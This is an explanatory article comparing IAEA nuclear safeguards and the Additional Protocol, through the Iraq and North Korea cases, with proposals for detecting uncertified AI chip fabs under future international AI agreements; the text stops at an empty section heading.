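# Undeclared nuclear facilities and the IAEA Additional Protocol as a model for finding uncertified AI chip fabs

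## Declared nuclear sites, certified chip fabs and what is being compared

An undeclared nuclear facility is a site that a state was required to report to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) but did not. The IAEA checks civilian nuclear activity. Until the 1990s its inspectors mostly visited sites that governments had declared, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. The main legal response was the 1997 Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to a state's inspection agreement that widens what the state declares and where inspectors may go.

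Some proposed international agreements on AI would run into the same difficulty. They would control AI through the specialised chips it runs on, starting at the factories, or fabs, that make those chips. Inspectors would approve each fab and count its output, but they would still need a way to find out about AI chips made elsewhere.

Inspecting every site on a list shows whether the list is right about those sites, but not whether any sites are missing from it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which proposes checks on AI chips sold abroad, draws this warning from the IAEA's failure to detect what Iraq was doing in the late 1980s, which it attributes partly to the agency's early reliance on "mechanistic, facility-based inspections."

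### Fissile material and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, in practice uranium or plutonium, whose atoms can split in a chain reaction fast enough to explode. Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the reaction. Enrichment, usually done by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, raises that share to between 3% and 5% for most power reactors and to around 90% for weapons. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel as a reactor runs. A reprocessing plant then dissolves the used fuel and separates the plutonium chemically. The IAEA estimates that about 8 kg of plutonium is enough for one bomb and calls that amount a "significant quantity".

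Inspectors track nuclear material because obtaining it is the hardest step towards a weapon, while bomb design and assembly are relatively simple, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). Uranium and plutonium are also rare and radioactive, which makes them unusually easy to track. AI chips, by contrast, emit no radiation that a border detector could pick up (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). However, ordinary nuclear power uses the same technology as weapons production, and centrifuges that make reactor fuel can make weapon material once their operators rearrange them.

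The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, is a bargain based on that overlap. States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept IAEA inspection of their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five states that already had the bomb (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) agree to negotiate towards disarmament. Nearly every country has joined. By Baker's count, four states developed nuclear weapons outside the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea left.

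The IAEA's checks are called safeguards. Each state reports how much nuclear material it holds and where. Inspectors then test the report by counting and weighing items, taking samples, sealing containers and leaving cameras running between visits. Baker argues that even false reports help, because a state with something to hide must then tell a much more detailed lie, which is easier for inspectors to contradict. But these checks start from the state's own declaration. To find undeclared sites, the agency depends on voluntary tips from national intelligence services and on its own more limited information. Inspectors do not know where to go until this information points to a particular place.

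### From design to AI accelerator

Several companies help make an AI accelerator, a chip built for training and running AI models. A designer, most often the American company Nvidia, lays out the circuit. Nvidia owns no fabs, so it sends its designs to a contract manufacturer, usually the Taiwanese company TSMC.

Inside the fab, machines build the circuit in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon about 30 cm across. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a photosensitive coating, and other machines then add or etch away material following the pattern. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that print with it. Older lithography machines can still make AI chips, though less efficiently. Manufacturers group their production technologies into generations, or process nodes, with names such as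 "five-nanometre". A smaller number marks a newer generation that fits more transistors into the same area, though the number no longer measures any part of the chip.

A finished wafer holds dozens of large AI processors, which the manufacturer cuts into separate pieces called dies. Each processor needs very fast memory beside it. This high-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. Another plant then packages the processor and memory by mounting them side by side on a shared base. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) says that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging used for leading accelerators, with no current alternative at a comparable scale. Testing and assembly into servers follow packaging.

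Fabs are attractive to anyone drafting an agreement because this supply chain is so concentrated. According to the draft treaty notes on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips (the main processors), and most AI chips come from versions of its five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants can run. New generations of chips will make those figures out of date, but the concentration has lasted for years because so few firms can do each step.

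### What a certificate would cover

A certified fab is one that an agreement has approved and inspects, so that its AI chips enter an official count and carry any features the agreement requires. Published proposals use other terms for it and differ on what inspectors would check. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests inspectors could confirm that a fab stays under a maximum number of chips, makes only authorised designs and builds in agreed control mechanisms. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) centres on a registry where fabs record their production volumes, technical specifications and sales. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes giving each state-of-the-art chip its own digital identity.

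Although the risky activity happens in data centres, there are two reasons to begin with the factories that make the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. Developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, so a violator could avoid having a single conspicuous building, but every chip still has to come through the same narrow supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if every new chip goes straight into a monitored facility, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins, because the hidden stock cannot grow after that. This would no longer hold if a productive fab operated outside the scheme, since it would keep adding chips that no inspector had counted and the search would never end.

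No such agreement exists as of December 2026. No international body certifies fabs or inspects them for AI chips, so strictly speaking every fab in the world is uncertified. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the full text of an agreement based on tracking chips in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but they concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

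The AI agreements that governments reached in the autumn of 2026 fall some way short of fab inspections. After a September summit in Washington, the United States and China announced a channel for handling AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described the meeting as producing no major breakthroughs. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents agreed in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither report mentions inspecting chip production.

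Two wider declarations come closer. In September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, joined by the European Commission, asked United Nations members to consider a new body that would set AI standards and verify compliance. That request concerns AI models. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China and Japan did not sign, though the Netherlands, home of ASML, did. The San Francisco Declaration of November 2026 concerns the AI supply chain and aims to stop unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) names ten signatories, including the United States, Japan and South Korea but not Taiwan or the Netherlands. The declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to *U.S. and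 nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (Radar Digital, 2026).

The US Congress has also been working on chip laws. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes a bill that would make chipmakers do more to stop smugglers from getting AI technology to China. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that in early December lawmakers were still trying to get a group of chip measures into the year-end defence bill. Smuggling is a separate problem from uncertified fabs because it concerns where chips go after they leave a known factory. A fab could report every chip it made, and some could still end up with a forbidden buyer.

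### Three cases behind the word "uncertified"

"Uncertified" production could mean a hidden factory, a visible one that never joined the certification scheme, or extra chips from a factory that inspectors visit every month. *Additional Protocol*, a guide to the protocol from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research centre, gives a nuclear example of each.

| Chip production | Nuclear counterpart | Example | What inspectors lack |
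|---|---|---|---|
| Secret fab in a state that joined the agreement | Undeclared facility | Iraq before 1991 | Knowledge of the site |
| Fab operating openly outside the scheme | Plant in a state outside the NPT | India | A right to enter and to limit output |
| Unreported output at a certified fab | Diversion from a declared site | North Korea, discovered in 1992 | A true count |

**A secret fab** would violate a chip agreement if the state that built it had joined the agreement. Iraq, a party to the NPT, violated its safeguards agreement in the same way when it built nuclear facilities without declaring them. Some of the processes that make AI chips also make smartphone processors, so a secret fab could operate openly as a phone-chip factory and leave part of its production unreported. An inspector would need a reason to visit, but could then tell the products apart by examining them, since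 current AI chips have far more high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices.

Koopmanschap and Barten think a fab for leading AI chips is too large and complex to build covertly today. They expect this to remain true for some years and then become less so. If dangerous AI comes to need less computing power, a smaller and simpler fab will be enough to pose a risk. They think hidden data centres would become hard to find before hidden fabs did, however.

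**A fab operating openly outside the scheme** is in a known location. India never signed the NPT and so never accepted inspection of all its nuclear material. Its Additional Protocol places only certain facilities under safeguards and gives inspectors no access to undeclared ones. Outsiders know that India has other nuclear plants but have no right to enter them. The equivalent would be a fab in a country that stayed out of a chip agreement, or an exempted fab in a member state, perhaps one that made only older kinds of chip.

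If China stayed out, it would be the obvious place for uncertified fabs. Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers were ordering few of the Nvidia chips available to them as China tried to build its own "chip stack", which he thought was probably many years behind. A large commercial fab in China would be easy to find. Estimating how many AI chips it made would be harder, and limiting that number would be harder still. The proposals rely on pressure in this case. The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website would let members sell AI chips and chipmaking machines only to one another, so that a country would have to join to have a chip industry. Koopmanschap and Barten's regime goes further and would halt production at any fab that inspectors cannot track. Their analysis leaves aside legal and sovereignty questions, which are most of the difficulty when a fab is in a country that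 has refused to join.

**Unreported output at a certified fab** comes from a site that inspectors know about and have a right to enter, but whose operator deceives them about what happens there. North Korea took plutonium from a declared reactor and hid the activity when inspectors were present. A fab could run extra wafers between visits, or make an authorised design without the required control features. It could also write off good chips as scrap, which would be plausible because some dies on every wafer fail. Suppose a fab processes 10,000 wafers a month with 60 large dies on each. If 70% of the dies work and the fab reports 65%, it hides 30,000 working processors a month while reporting the correct number of wafers.

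Those processors would still need memory and packaging to be usable, which is a reason to count at several points along the supply chain. The draft treaty's notes propose monitoring memory production, packaging, testing and server assembly as well as the fabs. An operator who under-reported working dies would then also need unrecorded memory and an unrecorded packaging line.

A country can move from one case to another. North Korea diverted nuclear material while it was in the NPT, and later left. The notes to the draft treaty describe a similar risk with chips, so they call for more caution about selling chipmaking equipment, even to members, than about selling chips. An AI chip is useful for only a few years, but a country that joined, built up a chip industry with imported machines and then withdrew could keep producing chips for many years.

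## 1970 to 2003: inspection of declared sites and Iraq's hidden programme

Before the NPT, the IAEA inspected only particular nuclear plants and shipments, usually because the supplying country had made inspection a condition of the deal. The NPT required each member without nuclear weapons to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all the nuclear material in that country's peaceful activities. These agreements follow a model text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), better known as INFCIRC/153. Iraq's agreement took effect in February 1972, so it was in force throughout the country's secret weapons programme of the 1980s.

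### How a comprehensive safeguards agreement works

The state first sets up a national system for tracking nuclear material, sends the IAEA an initial report of its holdings and supplies design information for each facility. Mining and ore processing fall outside the main procedures, which start once uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel. The state and the agency then divide each facility into "material balance areas", zones where the operator can measure whatever enters and leaves.

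The operator records every addition and removal, and from time to time measures the stock that is physically there. Any gap between the books and the measured stock is "material unaccounted for":

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock*

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 290 kg. Its books should show 510 kg. If the operator finds only 508 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have taken it, or the instruments may be slightly off, so inspectors compare the gap with the known accuracy of the measurements. Telling theft from measurement error is harder at bigger plants. At a plant that handled 8,000 kg a year, a measurement error of 1% would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

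Inspectors therefore supplement the accounts with seals and cameras. An intact seal shows that nobody has opened the container since the last visit, and cameras cover the areas that inspectors cannot seal.

On routine inspections, inspectors may read the plant's records but may visit only "strategic points", which the state and the agency agree on in advance as places where measurement or observation is enough to track the material. The model text also limits inspection time, allowing a sixth of one inspector's working year for each reactor annually. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or more highly enriched uranium and a week's notice elsewhere, although they can make some visits unannounced. A state can refuse to accept a particular inspector.

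The agreement's objective is the "timely detection" of any diversion of significant quantities. *International Safeguards*, a set of lecture notes by Bunn, puts the threshold for highly enriched uranium at 25 kg of uranium-235, alongside the 8 kg for plutonium. The time allowed for detection depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into a bomb. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion within about a month for separated plutonium or fresh highly enriched uranium, within three months for the same material in used reactor fuel, and within a year for natural or low-enriched uranium.

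### Why the negotiators settled for declared sites

The model text gives the IAEA a "right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards cover all nuclear material in peaceful use, not only what a state has declared. Many people read it more narrowly. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Americans who had recently worked as IAEA inspectors said publicly that they could examine only what Iraq had declared. *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997) calls this narrower reading a misconception that conflicts with the clear language of the text.

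However, it was close to the truth as a description of what inspectors could do day to day. Kerr and Nikitin (2017), in *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, make the same distinction between the legal scope, which covers everything, and practice, in which the agency can inspect only facilities and activities that the government has declared. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, call this the difference between correctness and completeness. A declaration is correct if everything on it is accounted for, and complete if nothing is missing from it. The IAEA put nearly all its effort into correctness. It could request a special inspection outside declared sites, but came to regard that as confrontational.

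A committee of IAEA members negotiated the text containing these limits over 82 sessions from June 1970 to March 1971. Several countries with large nuclear industries had signed the NPT but would not ratify it until they had acceptable inspection terms, which gave them a strong bargaining position. Ungerer (1971), in *Safeguards*, set out the view of West Germany, one of the industrialised states without nuclear weapons. These states feared that inspections would hold back their nuclear industries while the nuclear powers escaped the burden. Ungerer valued the limits on access, inspection effort and information as guarantees against undue interference, and thought that without an agreement, ratification would have been harder in a number of countries.

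Japan's industry had similar concerns. Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company wrote that safeguards should differ from "internationally-sponsored spy activities". Their purpose was to create enough risk of detection to deter governments from diversion, and Imai thought that statistical analysis of material flows could do this better than occasional human observation. The Soviet negotiator praised the text for respecting the sovereign rights of states.

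There was also a technical case for concentrating on declared material. Nuclear material was the hardest part of a bomb to get, so it made sense to spend a limited budget on watching known stocks. Baker collects other explanations from experts, but notes that the experts usually offer little evidence. According to these explanations, negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find and report any secret plant, doubted that most states could build a complete fuel cycle on their own, and knew of no good way for the IAEA to search for secret plants. Rosenthal and colleagues think some of the limits were essential in 1970 but became harder to justify as enrichment and plutonium technology grew cheaper and more accessible.

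Two gaps mattered a great deal in Iraq. Under the standard arrangements, a state had to supply the design of a new facility only 180 days before nuclear material arrived there, so it could build almost an entire enrichment plant without telling the IAEA and still comply with its agreement. States also did not have to tell the agency when they exported nuclear equipment. A supplier could presume that an NPT member would use the equipment under safeguards, so reporting the sale seemed unnecessary.

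### What Iraq was doing

Iraq's main declared site was Tuwaitha, a large research centre near Baghdad that IAEA inspectors visited twice a year. According to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), they inspected two research reactors, a small fuel fabrication laboratory and a store there. Together these occupied little more than a quarter of the site. Iraq did some of its secret work in buildings next to the ones inspectors entered.

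Part of that work was on plutonium. *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, the Federation of American Scientists' digest of reports to the Security Council, describes three rounds of processing in a Tuwaitha laboratory that yielded about five grams, less than a thousandth of a significant quantity. However, Iraqi scientists had produced the plutonium by irradiating material in a reactor under IAEA safeguards, misusing a declared facility without the inspectors noticing.

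The larger plants were elsewhere, and the IAEA visited none of them before 1991.

| Site | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Al Qaim | Extracting uranium from phosphate ore |
| Al Jesira | Converting uranium into feed for enrichment |
| Tarmiya | Electromagnetic enrichment |
| Ash Sharqat | Planned duplicate of Tarmiya |
| Rashdiya and Al Furat | Developing and producing centrifuges |
| Al Atheer and Al Qa Qaa | Developing and producing the bomb itself |

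Iraq's biggest enrichment effort used electromagnetic isotope separation, a method that the United States had used during the Second World War and then abandoned. Machines called calutrons turn a uranium compound into a beam of charged atoms and send it through a strong magnetic field. The field bends the lighter uranium-235 into a curve with a radius about 0.6% smaller than that of uranium-238, so the two isotopes end up in different collectors. Each calutron separates very little at a time, so a useful plant needs many of them, with enormous magnets and a great deal of electricity.

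Iraq also worked on centrifuge and chemical enrichment. It had accumulated nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported to the IAEA, some from its own phosphate deposits and some from Brazil, Niger and Portugal. According to later conclusions reproduced by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, Iraq made industrial quantities of feed for the electromagnetic process but made centrifuge feed only at laboratory scale. Outside estimates put the whole programme's cost in the billions of dollars. The inspectors later had more than 50,000 square metres of floor space blown up, and they destroyed or disabled more than 1,900 pieces of equipment.

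How close Iraq came to a bomb is less certain. Rolf Ekeus, who led the UN commission on Iraq's other weapons, estimated in 1991 that Iraq could have had enough material for one device in as little as 12 to 18 months, according to Fischer's history of the IAEA. Iraq had made no more than a few grams of weapon-usable material by the time the war stopped the work.

### Why suppliers and intelligence services missed it

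Export controls did not stop Iraq from buying specialised nuclear equipment for its centrifuges and uranium conversion plants. Inspectors later uncovered a procurement network that Thorne describes as large, secure and well funded. Suppliers did not report equipment sales to the IAEA, so the agency could not compare the purchases with Iraq's declared activities, which would hardly have required such equipment.

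Foreign governments had some warning before the war from reports that Iraq had obtained centrifuge components, chiefly from Germany. Most observers assumed that Iraq would need years to master such a demanding technology. They overlooked its electromagnetic enrichment programme, and according to Fischer, a defecting Iraqi scientist's claim that it existed seemed incredible in early 1991.

Thorne objects to calling the method obsolete, because computers and particle accelerators had improved the relevant technology in the intervening 46 years. It was a poor choice only for someone who cared about cost. A government that wanted AI chips badly enough might likewise accept the waste of making them on older lithography machines, and inspectors who watched only for EUV equipment could miss this production.

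### How the programme came to light

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a US-led coalition drove it out in early 1991. On 3 April, the Security Council passed Resolution 687, requiring Iraq to declare everything related to nuclear weapons and the IAEA to inspect and dismantle it. Inspectors gained the right to travel anywhere without notice, enter any facility, copy or remove records and take samples. Fischer calls these rights unique. They came from Iraq's military defeat rather than its safeguards agreement, so the inspections described below show what inspectors can do with nearly unlimited access, which few governments would accept voluntarily.

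In its first declaration, on 18 April, Iraq denied having any weapon-usable material. Nine days later it admitted to some material and facilities but left out all the enrichment and weapons plants. By the time the first inspection team reached Tuwaitha in mid-May, the bombing had wrecked every important building. Iraqi staff had also stripped out equipment, burned records and scattered debris from elsewhere to hide what they had been doing.

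The team found the nuclear fuel that Iraq had declared before the war. Iraqi staff had moved the used fuel during the bombing and buried it in pits on farmland, and they readily showed the inspectors where it was. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, the inspectors noticed that the site had needed a huge supply of electricity and had rows of identical distribution cabinets. Neither fitted that description, but the team could not yet say what the site was for.

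Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha just after the inspectors left. The discs turned out to be calutron magnets. Veterans of the American wartime calutron project then studied the inspectors' photographs of Tarmiya, and their analysis, together with new reports of an electromagnetic programme, made the site's purpose much clearer.

A second team went to find the equipment in late June. Guards at the first military camp kept the inspectors out for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. After intelligence located it again, the team arrived unannounced at another camp. Guards refused the team entry, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two more drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying the equipment, much of it uncovered. Iraqi personnel fired warning shots. On 7 July,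 facing a Security Council deadline, Iraq declared its electromagnetic, centrifuge and chemical enrichment work.

Iraq still denied trying to build a bomb. In September inspectors followed another intelligence lead to two buildings in central Baghdad, where they found the weapons project's documents. Iraqi authorities took most of the papers away for about six hours and removed those on bomb design. When the inspectors refused to hand over other documents, the authorities held them in a car park for four days. The papers the team kept included a progress report on the design of an implosion bomb, which uses explosives to compress a core of fissile material. In October Iraq admitted to weapons research.

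By September 1994 inspectors had made 634 visits to 151 sites, but they learned important facts only after General Hussein Kamel, who had supervised Iraq's weapons programmes, defected in August 1995. Iraq then handed over a large store of documents that described a "crash programme" to make a single bomb from the highly enriched uranium fuel that the IAEA was safeguarding. Iraq planned to seize the fuel just after one of the twice-yearly inspections, which would have given it months before inspectors returned.

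Fischer considers the plan implausible for several reasons, but it revealed a weakness in the inspection schedule. The IAEA decided how often to visit each reactor or store based on the material held there, but a government in a hurry would combine the material from all of them. The next inspection would certainly have revealed the theft, but perhaps too late.

Environmental sampling mattered more for monitoring Iraq after the first discoveries than for making them. From 1992 the IAEA's team tested rivers, lakes and canals twice a year for isotopes that a hidden plant might release. By the end of 1996 it had found no sign of one.

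### The opposite error in 2002 and 2003

By the time inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, the IAEA had concluded that it had neutralised the old programme. But according to FAS's summary of its reports from that year, the IAEA also warned that finding "no indication" of forbidden work did not establish that none existed. Iraq still had the programme's scientists and probably some of the documents.

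In September 2002 the British government said in a dossier that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. The following month most US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, partly because it had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes that they thought were for centrifuges. Iraq denied the allegations, but its record made the denials hard to believe.

The inspectors returned in November. The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation into the war, records that the IAEA carried out 139 inspections at about 106 locations in this first phase. The agency concentrated on places that other governments had named and on buildings that satellite images showed Iraq had built or altered since 1998. Inspectors got into these sites readily and found no prohibited nuclear activity, but they had difficulty arranging private interviews with Iraqi scientists.

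The agency also checked the intelligence claims one by one. Mohamed ElBaradei, its director general, reported that the documents describing a possible uranium purchase from Niger were not authentic. The Iraq Inquiry recounts that he found no indication that Iraq had tried to import uranium since 1990, or that the aluminium tubes were for centrifuges. He also found no sign of renewed nuclear work in the new and rebuilt buildings. ElBaradei expected Iraq's growing cooperation to allow a fuller assessment soon, but the United States and Britain invaded in March 2003.

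The occupying forces found no revived programme. Later that year the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that an Iraqi official working under the occupation gave an account consistent with the IAEA's findings. The inspectors had been right, but the governments that supplied the leads had neither waited for them to finish nor accepted their results.

### Declarations and tips as evidence

In the 1980s inspectors correctly verified Iraq's declared nuclear fuel, and it was still there in 1991. But checking that fuel more often or measuring it more accurately would not have led them to the undeclared site at Tarmiya. To find the site, they needed information from outside Iraq's declaration and a usable right to follow it up.

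There were many leads in 2002, but some important ones were wrong. An analyst in another country can find it hard to tell a forged contract from a real one, or to establish why a buyer wants aluminium tubes, whereas an inspector can visit the workshop and ask to see what it makes. The early leads in 1991 were also flawed, pointing the first team towards centrifuges when the largest enrichment effort was electromagnetic. The inspectors identified that effort by combining a defector's story, aerial photographs and their own observations on the ground. Iraq's false account of Tarmiya also helped, because it gave them a specific claim to check against the electricity supply.

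Access cannot settle every dispute, however. Inspectors can show that a suspected building is empty, but they cannot visit every building in a country. A government convinced that a hidden plant exists can respond to each empty building by naming another. Inspectors looking for an uncertified fab would face the same difficulty, so an agreement on chips would need a way to decide when they had followed up enough leads.

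## From 1992: North Korea, Syria and the limits of special inspections

In North Korea in 1992, inspectors showed that the government's declaration was false before they had found anything hidden. They did this with laboratory tests on samples from a plant that the government had declared and let them enter. In Iraq, they had needed a defector, aerial photographs and powers gained through a war to show that a declaration was false.

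North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but the comprehensive safeguards agreement that the treaty requires took effect only in April 1992. For most of that time, the IAEA officially knew of one site there that needed inspecting, a Soviet-supplied research reactor covered since 1977 by an older, narrower agreement. Albright (2000), in *Presentations by David Albright*, recounts that during an IAEA delegation's visit in 1991, North Korean officials came to the chief inspector's room late one night and told him about several more facilities, including reactors and a "radiochemical laboratory".

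American satellites had already photographed the laboratory, a long, narrow building at the Yongbyon nuclear centre, about 100 km north of Pyongyang. It was an unfinished reprocessing plant. Some analysts had taken it for a plutonium plant, while others had suspected a decoy because it was so easy to see.

In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had run the plant only once, in the spring of 1990. According to *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994), North Korea said this run had yielded about 100 grams of plutonium, roughly an eightieth of a significant quantity. The plutonium supposedly came from a few damaged fuel rods in a small reactor at Yongbyon that had operated since 1986.

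### Dating plutonium from traces

Inspectors took samples of the declared plutonium and the plant's waste. They also wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle freshly purified plutonium. Laboratories in Austria, elsewhere in Europe and in the United States then analysed the samples with more sensitive methods than the IAEA had used before. Albright thinks this surprised the North Koreans.

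One test measured the age of the plutonium. Plutonium from a reactor is a mixture of isotopes, and one of them, plutonium-241, slowly decays into another element, americium-241. About half of it decays in 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so freshly purified plutonium contains almost none, and the amount then grows at a known rate:

*americium-241 atoms per plutonium-241 atom = 2^(years since purification ÷ 14.3) − 1*

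For every 100 remaining atoms of plutonium-241, there are about 5 americium atoms after one year, 10 after two years and 16 after three. The test depends only on this ratio, so a smear too small to see is enough. The IAEA's results pointed to separate purification runs in 1989, 1990 and 1991. If North Korea had purified plutonium only in the spring of 1990, all the traces should have been the same age.

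Another test checked whether the plutonium and the waste came from the same fuel. In a reactor, some uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and becomes plutonium-239, and some of that absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240. The longer the fuel is irradiated, the larger the share of plutonium-240. Reprocessing cannot change that share, because isotopes of the same element behave almost identically in chemical reactions. The declared plutonium product and the traces left in the waste and the glove boxes should therefore have had the same share of plutonium-240. They did not, which implied that the plant had processed other fuel as well. The IAEA also calculated that the fuel had been irradiated more heavily than North Korea claimed, which would have produced more plutonium.

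In a briefing to the Security Council, published by the IAEA (1993), Hans Blix, then the agency's director general, compared the declared plutonium and the declared waste to "two gloves which don't match". There had to be other waste that belonged with the plutonium, and other plutonium that belonged with the waste. A ratio can show that another batch existed but not how big it was, and Blix said that the analysis could not establish whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

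Albright describes two explanations that the inspectors considered. North Korea might have a few tens of grams of extra plutonium if it had reprocessed more fuel from the old research reactor, or several kilograms if it had removed much of the first load of fuel from the newer reactor. Albright put the possible total at 6 to 13 kg, enough for one or perhaps two bombs, but warned that such estimates might be too high because nobody wanted to underestimate the stock.

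North Korea attributed the inconsistencies to two causes. It said that waste from its 1975 experiments, when it had separated a few grams of plutonium, had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had misjudged how irradiation varied between fuel rods. Some American and IAEA officials thought this could explain a few of the inconsistencies, though not the glove-box measurements. North Korea supplied few of the operating records that might have settled the matter.

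### The waste sites and the request for access

The missing waste was easier to look for than the missing plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium is no bigger than a fist, but according to Blix's briefing, separating each kilogram produces about 200 cubic metres of waste. Two places at Yongbyon looked as though they might hold that waste.

One was a building about 150 metres from the reprocessing plant. IAEA officials asked to see it in September 1992. According to Albright, their hosts drove them to a coal plant instead, and let them into the right building only after a weekend. Guards made them leave their equipment at a checkpoint. Inside they saw military stores in what looked like a one-storey building, and some of them left doubting that it had anything to do with nuclear waste. Satellite photographs taken during construction, however, showed a lower storey that workers had since hidden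 behind banked-up earth. They also showed two trenches running from the reprocessing plant, apparently for pipes.

The other site was outdoors. In early photographs it had the pattern of round and square holes typical of waste stores at Soviet-supplied research reactors, including the one at Tuwaitha in Iraq. By the autumn of 1992 workers were covering it with earth. They also removed the road to it and planted trees and shrubs.

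Blix first asked for an informal visit, relying on North Korea's standing invitation to see any site, declared or not. This seemed less dramatic than a special inspection, which the IAEA had never demanded at an undeclared site. North Korea refused, saying that both sites were military and objecting that the agency was using another country's intelligence. The IAEA replied that its own samples had cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore information about where the missing waste might be.

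On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection. *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) reproduces the rules, which allow such an inspection if the information a state provides "is not adequate for the Agency to fulfil its responsibilities". The agency must first consult the state, and it gets access to extra places only "in agreement with" the state. If they disagree, the Board of Governors, the committee of member states that oversees the agency, can decide that access is "essential and urgent" and call on the state to give it without delay, but the rules don't let inspectors enter a building against the state's will.

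The Board met in closed session later that month. Agency staff explained the sample results and showed the satellite photographs, an unusual use of one government's intelligence by an international body. On 25 February the Board declared access essential and urgent and asked for another report within a month. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, which requires three months' notice of withdrawal.

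On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance with its agreement for denying access, and referred it to the Security Council. Without that access, the IAEA was "not able to verify" that no material had gone into weapons, but the Board did not accuse North Korea of hiding plutonium. In June, North Korea suspended its withdrawal days before it would have taken effect, but the inspectors still could not visit the two sites.

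### How the 1994 deal postponed the question

In the spring of 1994, North Korea unloaded the reactor's roughly 8,000 fuel rods, which eliminated another way to check its declaration. The IAEA had wanted to measure a few hundred rods from chosen positions in the reactor. If the rods had been there since 1986, as North Korea said, the country could not have taken several kilograms of plutonium from an earlier load. Less heavily irradiated rods would suggest that it had replaced the original ones.

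Inspectors needed to know each rod's position in the reactor because rods near the centre absorb more neutrons than rods at the edge. Without that information, they could not tell a recent replacement from an older rod that had been near the edge. North Korea refused to let them choose rods during unloading and offered samples from the storage pond afterwards, when nobody could reconstruct the positions. It had told the agency that unloading would take two months, but with a new machine it removed nearly half the fuel by 27 May. On 2 June the IAEA said it had lost the chance to select rods while their positions were known.

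By then the United States was more worried about the plutonium still inside the unloaded fuel, which Albright estimated at 25 kg, give or take 8 kg. Former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang and helped restart talks. In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze its reactors and reprocessing plant in return for two modern power reactors and, until they were ready, fuel oil. IAEA inspectors would monitor the freeze.

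According to a report circulated by the United Nations (1996), the IAEA would verify North Korea's 1992 declaration only once a significant part of the new power reactors was complete, but before key nuclear components arrived. The negotiators had expected to reach that stage in about five years. By 2000 the project was so far behind that Jon Wolfsthal, an American analyst who had worked at Yongbyon, thought the components might not be needed until 2007.

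The bargain kept the unloaded fuel out of the reprocessing plant for eight years, a substantial gain, but it depended on inspectors watching particular buildings. Enriching uranium needs neither a reactor nor a reprocessing plant, so North Korea could pursue it elsewhere while the freeze held. In October 2002 the United States said North Korea was secretly doing so, which North Korea denied. Fuel oil shipments stopped soon afterwards.

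That December North Korea disabled the seals and cameras at Yongbyon and expelled the inspectors. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General* on these events noted that the agency still could not verify the 1992 declaration. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT, and in October 2006 it tested a nuclear bomb.

### What the IAEA has seen since 2009

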